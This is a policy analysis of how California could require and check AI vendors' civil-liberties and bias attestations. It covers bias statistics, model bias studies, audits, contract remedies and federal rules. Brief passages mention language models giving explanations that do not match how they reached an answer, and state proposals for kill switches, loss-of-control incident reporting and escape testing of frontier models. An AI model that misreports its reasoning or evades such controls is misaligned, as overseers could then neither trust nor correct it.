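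Lawyers disagree about whether these rules define adverse impact. Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues (2025) write in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* that it now requires a "substantial disparity" in selection rates, while Ogletree Deakins (2025) reports that the Council dropped the proposed definition from the final text. Either way, the rules contain no percentage that a vendor can treat as safe.

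The sources also disagree about whether the rules require anti-bias testing. Waddell and colleagues list it as a requirement, but Orrick's *California's New AI Employment Rules* (2025) treats it as evidence rather than a duty. Orrick's reading fits the text better, because the rules only make the presence or absence of testing relevant to a claim or defence. An employer that hasn't tested is still at a disadvantage if it is sued.

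An earlier draft would have made companies liable for aiding and abetting if they merely designed or sold a hiring tool, but the final version does not. A vendor can still be liable as an employer's "agent" if it does something employers traditionally do, such as screening applicants. A contractor that uses its own software to shortlist candidates for a department therefore faces more legal risk than one that licenses the same software to the department's staff.

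"Harmful bias" may also cover more than illegal discrimination. In its July 2024 profile of generative AI risks, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes under the term differences in performance between groups or languages and the amplification of existing social biases. One of its examples is an image generator that underrepresents women when asked for pictures of judges. A department that puts such a picture on a recruitment poster may discourage some people from applying, even though the picture doesn't cause any applicant to lose a job.

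NIST also points out that "harm" implies a comparison, and that people disagree about what to compare with. Its examples involve AI leaving someone worse off than they would have been without it, whereas California's regulations mainly compare groups with each other. Suppose caseworkers used to approve 60% of one group and 40% of another, and a new tool approves 60% and 45%. The tool has narrowed the gap, but the remaining 15-point gap could still be a disparate impact. A vendor that reports only the improvement omits that remaining gap, which is the figure that matters most under state law.

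### Measuring bias in a screening tool

Suppose a department uses a tool to decide which job applicants get an interview. The tool selects 60% of group A and 45% of group B. The simplest measure of the disparity divides the lower selection rate by the higher one, which gives 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75.

A federal rule of thumb generally treats a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, so this tool would attract scrutiny. But the ratio does not show whether the gap could be due to chance. To check that, one compares the gap with its standard error, which is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance if the tool treated both groups alike. The standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*) × 2/*n*), where *p* is the overall pass rate, here 0.525, and *n* is the number of people in each group.

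| | 200 people in each group | 40 people in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Number passed | 120 and 90 | 24 and 18 |
| Ratio of pass rates | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gap | 15 points | 15 points |
| Standard error | 5.0 points | 11.2 points |
| Gap in standard errors | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Probability of a gap this large by luck | About 0.3% | About 18% |

Statisticians usually take a gap of about two standard errors as a sign that luck alone is an unlikely explanation. The gap in the larger test is well above that threshold, but the smaller test is inconclusive because its results are compatible with a true gap of 37 points and also with a gap of 7 points in group B's favour. If a vendor reports "no statistically significant bias" from a test of 40 people per group, a reviewer should ask for a bigger test. In this example, a 15-point gap would reach two standard errors with about 89 people in each group.

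Very large tests have the opposite problem, because even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 10,000 people in each group, pass rates of 60% and 58% are nearly three standard errors apart, although their ratio is 0.97, which is close to parity. NIST's guide to managing bias in AI (2022) describes both ratio and significance tests and notes that courts have split over whether a claimant needs both. A vendor should report the ratio, the gap and the number of people tested.

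The measured disparity also depends on whether approvals or rejections are compared. If a benefits tool approves 96% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.94, which looks acceptable. But members of the second group are two and a half times as likely to be rejected (10% versus 4%).

Selection rates also don't measure whether the tool's decisions were right. Suppose the department later interviews everyone in the larger test and finds that 120 people in group A and 80 in group B were qualified.

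| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people who passed | 108 of 120 (90%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Unqualified people who passed | 12 of 80 (15%) | 18 of 120 (15%) |
| Everyone who passed | 120 of 200 (60%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Share of those passed who were qualified | 90% | 80% |

The results support three correct descriptions of the tool. It is even-handed in its error rates, because a qualified person has a 90% chance of passing in either group. It favours group A in its selection rates. The last row shows that a pass is weaker evidence that a member of group B is qualified, and an interviewer who noticed this might start to discount a pass from that group.

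The vendor cannot fix this by improving every measure at once. To raise group B's pass rate to 60%, the tool would have to pass 30 more people, of whom at most 8 could be qualified. More generally, when two groups have different shares of qualified people, a tool that makes mistakes cannot have equal error rates for both groups and also make a pass equally reliable for both.

This conflict was central to a dispute over COMPAS, the software in California's inventory that scores incarcerated people. *Machine Bias* (ProPublica, 2016) examined its use in a Florida county. Among defendants who were not charged with a new crime within two years, the software had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The software's maker used a different definition of fairness, replying that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both races.

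The figures also depend on who decided which people were "qualified". If that label comes from old performance reviews by prejudiced managers, equal error rates across groups only mean that the tool reproduces the managers' judgments with equal accuracy for each group. NIST warns that efforts to reduce bias concentrate on data and algorithms and overlook such human and institutional sources of bias.

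A vendor should therefore explain which measure it chose and why. The most important error is probably a wrongful denial for a tool that decides who gets food assistance, and a wrongful accusation for one that flags suspected fraud.

The federal rule of thumb is in doubt. It comes from the 1978 *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which informed California's first draft of its employment rules. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of federal employment law. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind parts of them in November, effective January 2027. Neither step repeals California's law, and under its regulations, federal methods are "a floor and not a ceiling". Experts interviewed in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR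 in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026) advised employers to keep checking for adverse impact, which is sound advice for anyone selling to the state.

### Three studies of language models

Researchers often test a language model for bias by changing only a person's name or gender in a document and comparing the results. The two versions are otherwise identical, so any difference in the results can't be due to unequal qualifications.

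In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models in Long-Term Care*, Rickman (2025) created male and female versions of the records of 617 older people receiving care from a London local authority. Language models summarized both versions, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often. Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any of the study's measures.

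The study is especially relevant to state buyers because summarizing looks like a harmless use. If a caseworker sees only the summary, a woman whose needs it understates could get less care. The two models also produced different results, so a vendor has to test the model it sells rather than answer that language models are biased or that its model is like the others.

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by having them score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned names. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower scores. The researchers estimated that these differences in scores would change the chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points.

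That is far less than the 15 points in the worked example, and a test with 200 people per group would almost certainly miss it. But it could affect thousands of people over hundreds of thousands of applications. The pattern is also easy to overlook in a test that reports race and sex separately. California's regulations expressly cover discrimination based on a combination of characteristics, so vendors should test combinations where they have enough data.

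Many vendors will cite human review of every output as a safeguard, but reviewers can adopt an AI's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés alongside a simulated AI. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time. Because the AI was simulated and some of its biases were severe, this figure does not predict how state employees would behave with a real product. The study is still a good reason not to accept human review as a safeguard without evidence that reviewers sometimes disagree with the tool.

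The models in the first two studies are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse. The studies' methods are still useful, because a vendor can swap names in a few thousand test documents at little cost and without collecting anyone's race or gender.

### What to put in an attestation about bias

The employment rules already provide an outline for the attestation. Waddell and colleagues list six aspects of anti-bias testing that count as evidence: its quality, effectiveness, recency, scope, results, and the employer's response to those results. The employer's response is the most revealing because it connects the test of results to the test of governance.

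A weak attestation for the screening tool would be "We are committed to fairness and regularly audit our models for bias." A more useful one might read: "In May we tested version 3.2 on 400 past applications, half from people over 40. It passed 45% of the applicants over 40 and 60% of the younger ones. We traced much of the gap to a score for recent graduation, which we removed. On 400 new applications, the rates were 54% and 59%. Our head of product safety can block a release if the pass rate for applicants over 40 falls below 0.8 times the rate for younger applicants."

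A bidder may be reluctant to admit this problem, but the admission lets a reviewer ask whether removing the score made the tool worse at finding qualified people, and why the company chose 0.8.

The governance part of the attestation should name the person responsible and explain what triggers a new test, who can stop a release, and how complaints reach the people who can fix the product. The California Department of Technology (CDT) risk form contains sample safeguards that a vendor can check its answer against. CDT suggests regular bias audits, test cases that represent different groups, and a clear way for people to appeal.

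Some of the results depend on the buyer. If the department raises the score applicants need for an interview, selection rates will change, perhaps by different amounts for each group. The vendor cannot know the department's cut-off or applicants in advance, which is one reason critics doubt that anyone can certify a product as unbiased before deployment. The vendor can report results at several cut-offs and promise to help the department repeat the test with its own applicants.

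Vendors may also want an outside audit, but a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits* said the market for credible auditors "may not fully be there". Many vendors will instead cite NIST's general framework for managing AI risks, which the state's manual refers departments to. They should say which version they are citing, because NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), and the White House has told it to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

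### Speech, voting, autonomy, detention and surveillance

Selection rates don't help with most of the civil liberties in the order. It is more useful to ask, for each one, whether a violation could come from the vendor's own conduct, the model's output, or the department's use of the product. A vendor can promise the most about its own conduct and the least about the department's use.

**Free speech** protections mainly limit the government. A company that keeps insults out of its chatbot's answers is not normally violating anyone's constitutional rights, but a department that uses the same model to delete critical comments from its public forum might be. The vendor could attest that the product only flags comments, that an employee must decide whether to remove them, and that a log records the comment, the reason and the decision. If the tool helps residents write to a state agency, the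 vendor can also test it by requesting letters for and against the same proposal and comparing how often it refuses each.

For **voting**, the greatest risk usually comes from the product's output, because a wrong deadline can keep someone from voting. Even a product unrelated to elections can make this mistake. For example, people may ask a motor vehicles chatbot how to register to vote. The vendor could configure the chatbot to refer them to the official election website, and test this in every language it supports. Users may also try to generate false messages about polling places, so the vendor needs rules against this and a way to detect it. A general promise to obey federal voting law would add little because, according to a summary on Mondaq, the Supreme Court's recent decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* narrowed liability for discriminatory results under the Voting Rights Act.

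**Human autonomy** is the vaguest item on the list. It could mean that a system should not manipulate people, or that people should be able to refuse or challenge an automated decision. The vendor controls whether the product pressures users to continue a conversation or conceals that they are talking to a machine, while the department controls whether users can reach an employee. NIST's profile adds automation bias, or excessive deference to an automated system, which threatens the caseworker's autonomy. The vendor could provide a log of how often staff reject the tool's recommendations as evidence that they still use their own judgment. If staff almost never reject them, the tool may be very accurate, or staff may have stopped checking.

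**Detention** depends on how the buyer uses the software's output, but a parole system that recommends a response to a violation can still strongly influence whether someone returns to custody. The vendor could require officers to write down their reasons before accepting a recommendation, and could store the data and software version behind each recommendation so that a lawyer can challenge it later. It should also report how often the system wrongly rates people in each group as dangerous. A vendor whose product is unsuitable for these decisions can say so and prohibit that use in the contract.

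Both vendors and departments can conduct **surveillance**. A vendor might collect data about residents for its own purposes, and it can truthfully promise not to. A department might use an ordinary document assistant to compile profiles of protesters from their social media posts. CDT's form requires that a system not "improperly" carry out large-scale, indiscriminate monitoring, but it does not explain when such monitoring would be proper. A vendor can state more specifically that its product has no face recognition, requires a case number for every search, and deletes results after 30 days.

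Without search logs, nobody can tell whether an employee looked up a former spouse. But a detailed log is also a sensitive record of the people searched for, and many government customers do not want the vendor to see it. The department could keep the log and let an independent officer inspect it. The vendor should then attest that the logging function exists, not that nobody has misused the product.

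### What three vendors prohibit

Large AI companies publish usage policies that list what customers may not do with a model. A bidder could reasonably attach these policies to a certification. The table compares OpenAI's policy of October 2025, Anthropic's of September 2025 and Google's of December 2024. The companies revise them often, so a bidder should attach the version in force and give its date.

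| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Bans face recognition databases without consent, live biometric identification in public for law enforcement, and social scoring | Bans tracking people's location, emotions or communications without consent, and predictive policing | Bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent |
| Elections | Bans political campaigning, lobbying and election interference | Bans election misinformation and targeting voters individually, but allows ordinary political writing | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes that are meant to deceive |
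| Decisions about people | Requires human review of high-stakes decisions, including those on housing, jobs and essential government services | Bans parole and sentencing decisions; requires expert review of some consumer uses | Requires human supervision where automated decisions could seriously harm people's rights, such as in employment and social welfare |

On elections, OpenAI has the broadest ban and Google the narrowest. A candidate's volunteer who asks for a draft speech would break OpenAI's rule, but probably not Google's or Anthropic's. Political speech is also a right that the order is meant to protect, so a broad ban isn't necessarily better for civil liberties. Anthropic relaxed its earlier ban on campaign material for much the same reason, saying it wanted to allow legitimate political discourse.

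Google's surveillance rule is short and potentially very broad. Read literally, it could prohibit a lawful fraud investigation, because investigators do not ask suspects for consent. OpenAI names particular surveillance techniques, which makes a violation easier to recognize but leaves more room for methods not on the list. Anthropic also bans the use of its products for government censorship, so its policy addresses the order's concern with free speech more directly.

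All three policies mainly restrict the customer. When the customer is a state department, a vendor that cites its policy is offering the department's promise as evidence of the vendor's safeguards. That promise has some value if the vendor enforces it, so a reviewer should ask how the vendor detects violations, whether it can detect them when the department keeps its data private, and how many accounts it has suspended. Google's policy allows exceptions where the public benefit outweighs the harm, and Anthropic can adapt its restrictions for selected government customers. The vendor should therefore state whether the department's contract contains any exception.

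A company that builds on one of these models has to pass the restrictions on to its own customers. If a reseller advertises a Claude-based case management system for parole decisions, the advertised use conflicts with the developer's policy. A reviewer could find this conflict in a few minutes by comparing the policy with the sales brochure.

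## Checking an attestation and acting on a false one

Even an honest vendor can be wrong about how its product will behave once a department has set it up. Daniel C. Kim, in *California's AI Executive Order Is a Good Start*, compares asking for a certificate of unbiased AI to asking a carmaker to promise that drivers won't crash. Kim directed DGS under two governors and now works for the Weideman Group, a Sacramento government affairs firm whose clients may have a stake in the outcome.

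Bias, in his view, shows up in particular uses and data sets, under conditions that nobody fully foresaw. For example, a vendor might test a benefits assistant on typed applications, and the department might then connect it to scanned handwritten ones. The problem may extend beyond configuration, since even developers often cannot fully predict or control what their AI systems do, according to *Procuring Public Sector AI*, a guide from Pitt Cyber, a University of Pittsburgh institute.

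This is a convincing objection to a certificate that promises results. But section 1 of N-5-26 concerns "policies and safeguards", which a vendor controls. A vendor can truthfully state that it ran a certain test in May, even if it can't guarantee how the product will behave in December.

The car comparison also partly supports certification. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the federal regulator buys cars to test and can order recalls. Carmakers therefore have to design their brakes knowing that someone may check them, even though the certificate itself doesn't prevent crashes. Kim similarly thinks certifications help to set expectations and work best alongside something that catches problems in use.

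He proposes three such checks: joint testing before launch, regular audits afterwards, and logs that someone reviews. He would also match the scrutiny to the risk. Officials have told him that routine, low-risk uses wait months for approval alongside high-stakes ones, and that contracts still require disclosure when AI plays no meaningful role in them. Requiring every vendor to answer the same certification questions would make this worse.

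### Contracts without a right to check

In June 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Jae Yeon Kim and Kesari, 2026). The paper classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Of the provisions, 77% were boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency (including audit rights), and 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability (about 90 provisions, or fewer than one for every two contracts).

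A count of clauses doesn't measure their strength, and one good audit clause may be enough. Some of the California contracts may also predate the state's 2025 AI terms. Still, the figures suggest that many departments have bought AI without securing the right to test it for bias.

Michigan's unemployment agency signed a contract in 2013 for a system called MiDAS, which wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud over two years. Kim and Kesari report a false-positive rate of 93%, apparently meaning that 93% of the system's fraud findings were wrong. Neither the MiDAS contract nor the one for its replacement had meaningful provisions for bias testing or independent audits. A testing clause might have exposed the errors early, but only if someone at the agency had used it.

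Kim and Kesari recommend three reforms:

- standard contract clauses, based on the federal framework for managing AI risks
- quick approval for low-risk systems and a fuller review for high-risk ones, as in the city of San José
- a fact sheet from each vendor, covering training data, performance, known limits, bias results and updates, as a condition of both award and renewal

California already has standard clauses and a risk form, but it lacks the fact sheet. It retired the closest thing it had, the STD 1000, in February 2025. A certification under N-5-26 could fill that gap if vendors had to keep it up to date. State AI contracts last seven years on average in a national data set that Kim and Kesari cite, so a statement that a vendor signs only when it bids would be out of date for most of the contract. Under their rule, a contract for a risky system could not be renewed unless the system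 had been tested.

### Reviewing the documents

The cheapest check is to compare the attestation with the records behind it, between the bid deadline and the award:

1. Break the attestation into separate factual claims.
2. Ask for the record behind each one, such as a test report or a written procedure.
3. Check that the record covers the version on offer, and note who ran the test and when.
4. Compare the claims with public information, including the vendor's advertising and any lawsuits.

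This review might take one employee a day or two for a simple product. Most of the records come from the vendor, which can leave out tests that went badly. A reviewer can reduce this risk by asking for a list of every relevant test in the past year and a signed statement that the list is complete.

Unchecked answers can be badly wrong, as California learned when its inventory of high-risk automated systems, which Johnson examined, went from none to six.

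### Testing before launch

User acceptance testing means trials of a configured system by its buyer before it goes live. Daniel Kim wants this to be the main check because it covers the product as the department will use it. The state already does it for large technology projects. For an AI tool it could work as follows:

1. The department and the vendor set up a copy of the system with the planned settings, prompts and data connections.
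2. They write the test cases and agree on passing scores, which go into the contract.
3. Experienced staff decide the right answer to each case before they see the tool's answer.
4. The vendor fixes the failures, and the department reruns every case, including those the tool passed, since a fix can break something else.
5. The department accepts the system only when it meets the agreed scores.

The test mainly requires time from staff who know the program well. Kim points out that AI can now draft test cases that used to take analysts weeks, leaving staff to refine and approve them. The department should describe the test in its solicitation so that bidders can include the work in their price. The Open Contracting Partnership (2026), a nonprofit that advises governments on purchasing, recommends running a paid pilot before full deployment and asking vendors for real-world data rather than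 results from controlled benchmarks. Paying for the pilot also makes it easier for small companies to take part.

A short test can easily miss a rare failure. If a tool makes a harmful mistake in 1% of cases, the chance that 100 random test cases include no such mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 300 cases, it falls to about 5%. Even then, a group that makes up 2% of applicants would account for only about six of the 300 cases, so the department should add more cases from small groups.

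Kim calls for representative data, but for privacy reasons state policy allows only public data in a proof of concept. Invented applicants solve the privacy problem, but their cases include only the complications that somebody thought of. Basing some of these cases on past appeals that overturned a denial would make the test harder and more realistic.

### Monitoring after launch

N-5-26 does not address what happens once a system is running, and Kim would most like the state to close this gap. For a tool that scores risk, he suggests a quarterly audit in which staff would draw a new random sample of cases, decide each case themselves, compare their decisions with the tool's, and investigate the differences. At 20 minutes a case, a sample of 300 would take 100 hours each quarter.

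A quarterly audit can still be slow to find a problem. Suppose a tool handles 10,000 cases a month, and an update just after one audit raises its wrongful denials from 1% to 2% of cases. By the next audit, it has wrongly denied about 300 more people than it would have without the update. The sample would contain about six wrongful denials instead of three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The department should also rerun a fixed set of test cases whenever the vendor changes the model. The Open Contracting Partnership advises buyers to budget for model updates, and this budget should include the retesting.

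Kim wants logs to show how the system reached a decision, which inputs mattered and what would have changed the outcome. That is feasible for a tool that applies a formula, but a language model can write a plausible explanation that does not match how it produced its answer, so its explanation alone is weak evidence. Saving the inputs, settings, model version and output is better because a reviewer can then change one input and run the case again.

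Somebody also has to read the logs. Kim lists four possible triggers for a review: a complaint, a statistical anomaly, periodic sampling or a formal audit. Reviews triggered only by complaints would miss people who never learned that AI affected their case.

### Hiring an outside auditor

An outside audit makes the most sense for high-risk systems, or when the department lacks the skills to test a product itself. The parties agree on the scope and the auditor's access, the auditor examines records and tests the system, and the vendor responds to the findings. The department then checks that the vendor made the promised fixes.

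An audit is likely to be the most expensive check and could take weeks or months, so requiring one with every bid would deter small companies. Requiring one before launch or renewal would be more practical. The market is too new to have a reliable going rate. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives a state estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the state's auditor program, which is little help in estimating the price of one audit.

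An auditor can miss problems that fall outside the agreed scope or in systems the vendor won't open. The findings also apply only to the version examined. Kim suggests a lighter option, an independent adviser who would help a department run its own tests, much as a criteria architect helps the state on construction projects. He would leave the choice to each department.

### The September 2026 audit laws

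Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires GovOps to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations. These auditors may charge the companies they assess, but the payment may not depend on the result.

The second law regulates AI auditors more generally. The bill text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires GovOps to create a public registry of auditors and a way to report misconduct. Registered auditors may not assess their own work or assign an employee to audit a company where that person was responsible for the same subject in the past 12 months. Licensed accountants can meet their profession's existing standards instead.

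Newsom moved up both timetables in Executive Order N-9-26, nine days later:

| Task for GovOps | Deadline in the law | Date in N-9-26 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria and procedures for verification organizations | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Set up the auditor registry, fees and misconduct reporting | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Begin issuing registration numbers | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |

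The order does not change the ban on unregistered auditors, which starts on 1 January 2029. Both of the order's dates fall after Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor could withdraw the order, and the later deadlines in the laws would then apply.

The most useful part of AB 1405 for a state buyer is its list of what an audit report must contain. The auditor must describe the scope, the results, the evidence and possible remedies for each deficiency. The report must also explain what the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access or evidence. A reviewer should read those limits first. The auditor gives the report to the audited company, not its customers, so a department that wants a copy should require one in the contract.

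The registration rules apply to audits of controls "necessary for compliance with state law", so they may not cover every check of an attestation. An audit of a hiring tool's safeguards against unlawful discrimination would probably be covered, but one that only tests a contractual promise might not be. A department could avoid the uncertainty by requiring a registered auditor.

Under both laws, an auditor's status does not count as state approval. SB 813 does not amount to a state endorsement of any AI system, and AB 1405 requires a similar disclaimer about the auditors. A vendor that hires a designated organization and advertises its product as "California-certified" would mislead its customers.

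### Ordinary vendors or only frontier developers?

Neither law requires an ordinary state vendor to get an audit. SB 813 states that developers and operators need not hire a verification organization, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". AB 1405 places duties on auditors. A vendor may still choose an audit to support its attestation, and a department could ask for one in a solicitation.

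Other laws do require audits of particular products or developers. California's SB 1119 requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that Illinois requires annual outside audits of major frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models.

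In N-9-26, Newsom asked GovOps to study further measures, mostly for frontier developers. They included on-site verification organizations, a tested "kill switch" for frontier models, and wider reporting of incidents in which companies lose control of their AI. The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, go further. As summarized in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include:

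- baseline safety standards set by the state, which all AI companies would have to follow
- independent testing throughout training, development and deployment
- power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

The words "all AI companies" could cover a small firm that trains its own résumé screener. It is less clear whether they would cover a reseller or a company that only builds on another developer's model. The proposals need legislation, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on it in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

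An AI policy analyst quoted by MLex (2026) expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit", which may be right for frontier models. But a test of whether a model can escape its controls would not show whether a benefits tool treats older applicants fairly, so state buyers would still need their own checks.

### Contract remedies and the False Claims Act

When an attestation is wrong, the vendor may have known it was false, made an honest mistake, or made a true statement that a later update made false. The department should find out which happened before choosing a remedy.

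The state can seek contract remedies without proving that the vendor was dishonest. If the contract includes the attestation as a promise, a false statement in it can be a breach. Under the state's general provisions for technology, the department can give notice of a material breach and terminate for default if the contractor does not fix it in time. It can then buy a replacement and charge the contractor for the extra cost. If the attestation is only an attachment to the bid, the vendor may argue that it never became a contractual promise, so the contract should expressly include it.

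The threat of termination is weak when a department depends on the product. For example, a department can't easily switch off its only benefits system because an AI feature in it is faulty. The contract could therefore include smaller remedies, such as disabling the feature, withholding part of the payment, or making the vendor pay for a new test.

Under the California False Claims Act, a company is liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for public money or knowingly uses a false statement that is material to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth, so the state does not have to prove an intent to defraud. An executive who signs a statement about test results without asking whether anyone ran the tests is taking a serious risk.

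The act lets the state recover three times its damages, plus a civil penalty of $5,500 to $11,000 for each violation, before adjustment for inflation. Suppose a vendor lies about having tested its product, sends 24 monthly invoices, and causes $500,000 in damages. The state could recover $1.5 million in tripled damages. If a court counts each invoice as a violation, the unadjusted penalties add between $132,000 and $264,000.

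Employees who know that a vendor lied in its attestation have a financial reason to report it, because a private person can sue on the state's behalf and normally receives 15% to 33% of the recovery if the government takes over the case, or 25% to 50% if it does not. A vendor also has a reason to correct an honest mistake promptly, because it can become liable if it benefits from a false claim and doesn't disclose the error within a reasonable time after discovering it.

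It may be difficult to prove that the statement was material, meaning that it could naturally influence the state's decision to pay. If a department never read the attestation, or kept paying after it learned of the problem, the vendor can argue that the statement made no difference. DGS could strengthen the state's position by making the certification a condition of award and telling departments to keep a record of their review, although calling it a condition would not by itself prove that the statement was material.

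Heavy penalties could also make attestations less informative. A cautious lawyer will prefer a general commitment to fairness over a specific test result, because the commitment is almost impossible to prove false. The form therefore needs to require dates, versions and results, which vendors have little reason to volunteer.

The federal government has also linked contract terms to false claims liability. A 2026 executive order on diversity programs tells the attorney general to prioritize False Claims Act cases against contractors that violate a required clause, according to ExecutiveGov.

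### Certifications the state already requires

California vendors already sign several certifications, and these give DGS a choice of models:

| Certification | What the company states | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights (Public Contract Code section 2010), for contracts of $100,000 or more | It complies with the state's main laws against discrimination in business, employment and housing | The company signs under penalty of perjury |
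| Labor rulings (Public Contract Code section 10296) | It has had no more than one final federal contempt finding in two years for disobeying a court order to comply with the National Labor Relations Board | The state may rescind the contract |
| Iran Contracting Act, for contracts of $1 million or more | It is not on the state's list of companies with certain investments in Iran's energy sector, unless an exception applies | A penalty of $250,000 or twice the contract's value, whichever is greater, and three years' ineligibility |
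| Drug-free workplace (Government Code section 8355) | It has a policy and an awareness program, and gives employees a copy of the policy | Suspended payments, termination or ineligibility |

The civil rights certification is the closest in subject to N-5-26. The company also certifies that it does not use any policy toward a foreign nation or people to discriminate unlawfully. But the certification concerns the company's own compliance and requires no explanation. A software firm that treats its employees and customers fairly could sign it truthfully while selling a hiring tool that rejects too many older applicants.

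The drug-free workplace certification is closer in form. It commits the employer to specific steps without requiring a promise that no employee will ever use drugs. An AI certification could likewise list the safeguards a vendor must have, which would largely answer Daniel Kim's objection.

The Iran certification is easy to check because the state keeps a list of names. A department could not use a similar list to check whether a vendor's bias testing is adequate, so an automatic three-year ban would be hard to apply fairly. The department would first have to decide whether the vendor had lied, misunderstood the question or used a method that experts dispute.

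### Excluding companies that have lost in court

Suspension and ineligibility keep a company from winning future contracts. California authorizes them through separate laws on particular kinds of misconduct. Under Public Contract Code section 10285.1, for instance, a state agency may suspend a company for up to three years after a conviction for fraud, bribery or collusion involving public works. A public body may also reject a bidder as not responsible for a particular contract. In a 1972 construction case, the California Supreme Court held that before rejecting the low bidder on this ground, the body must tell the bidder what evidence it has and let the bidder respond.

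In section 3 of N-5-26, Newsom asked GovOps to recommend changes that would keep the state from contracting with companies "judicially determined to have unlawfully undermined privacy or ...". No recommendations have surfaced publicly. The section covers any company that sells to the state, whether or not it sells AI, but requiring a court's decision leaves out most of the ways in which accusations against companies end:

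| Event | Is it a judicial determination? |
|---|---|
| An attorney general sues the company | No, because the claims are only allegations |
| The company settles without admitting fault | Probably not, even if a judge approves the settlement |
| A privacy regulator fines the company | Probably not, unless a court upholds the finding |
| A judge issues a preliminary injunction | Probably not, because the judge finds only that a violation is likely |
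| A jury finds against the company, which appeals | Unclear |
| A court enters a final judgment that the company broke the law | Yes, if the violation undermined privacy or civil liberties |

The lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon over Grok's sexualized images would not be enough alone. Even a victory for the states might not qualify if the court found only that Musk's companies had deceived consumers about their safeguards. A False Claims Act judgment against a vendor for lying in its N-5-26 attestation might not qualify either, because the court would have found that the vendor cheated the state, but not necessarily that it undermined anyone's privacy or civil liberties.

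Such a narrow trigger makes sense because losing access to state contracts can ruin a company, and requiring a court's decision prevents officials from excluding a firm on suspicion or because they dislike its politics. But lawsuits take years, and a company with enough money can often settle before judgment.

But the trigger could also apply to some of the state's largest potential suppliers. In 2025, federal juries in San Francisco found Google and Meta liable in separate privacy cases over their collection of users' data. If verdicts like these count, section 3, read literally, would have the state stop buying from both companies, with no stated end date. GovOps would need to decide whether a ban waits for appeals, how long it lasts, whether it extends to affiliates, and whether a company can end it by changing its practices. The labor certification addresses the first two questions for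 labor cases by counting only final findings that can no longer be appealed and that were issued in the previous two years.

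## Selling to California when federal rules differ

A company that sells AI to both California and the federal government faces two different concerns about bias. California is concerned about models that treat some groups of people worse than others. The Trump administration wants models without a political slant, and it counts some attempts to correct group differences as a slant. One product can usually satisfy both governments. The harder conflict is over whether a company may limit what a government does with its AI. That conflict led the federal government to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

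### Federal rules on "unbiased" AI

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy first and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas"; the order's main example is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

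In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the principles. Agencies must obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy, model documentation, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad answers. They can also ask for more detail, such as the results of bias tests. These rules cover language models, so they don't apply to a simple formula for scoring job applicants.

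The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for agencies across the federal government, has also been drafting a standard AI clause. The first version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered AI in general. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), this version would have overridden a vendor's own licence terms. It would also have let the government use the product for any lawful purpose and barred the product from refusing work because of the vendor's discretionary policies.

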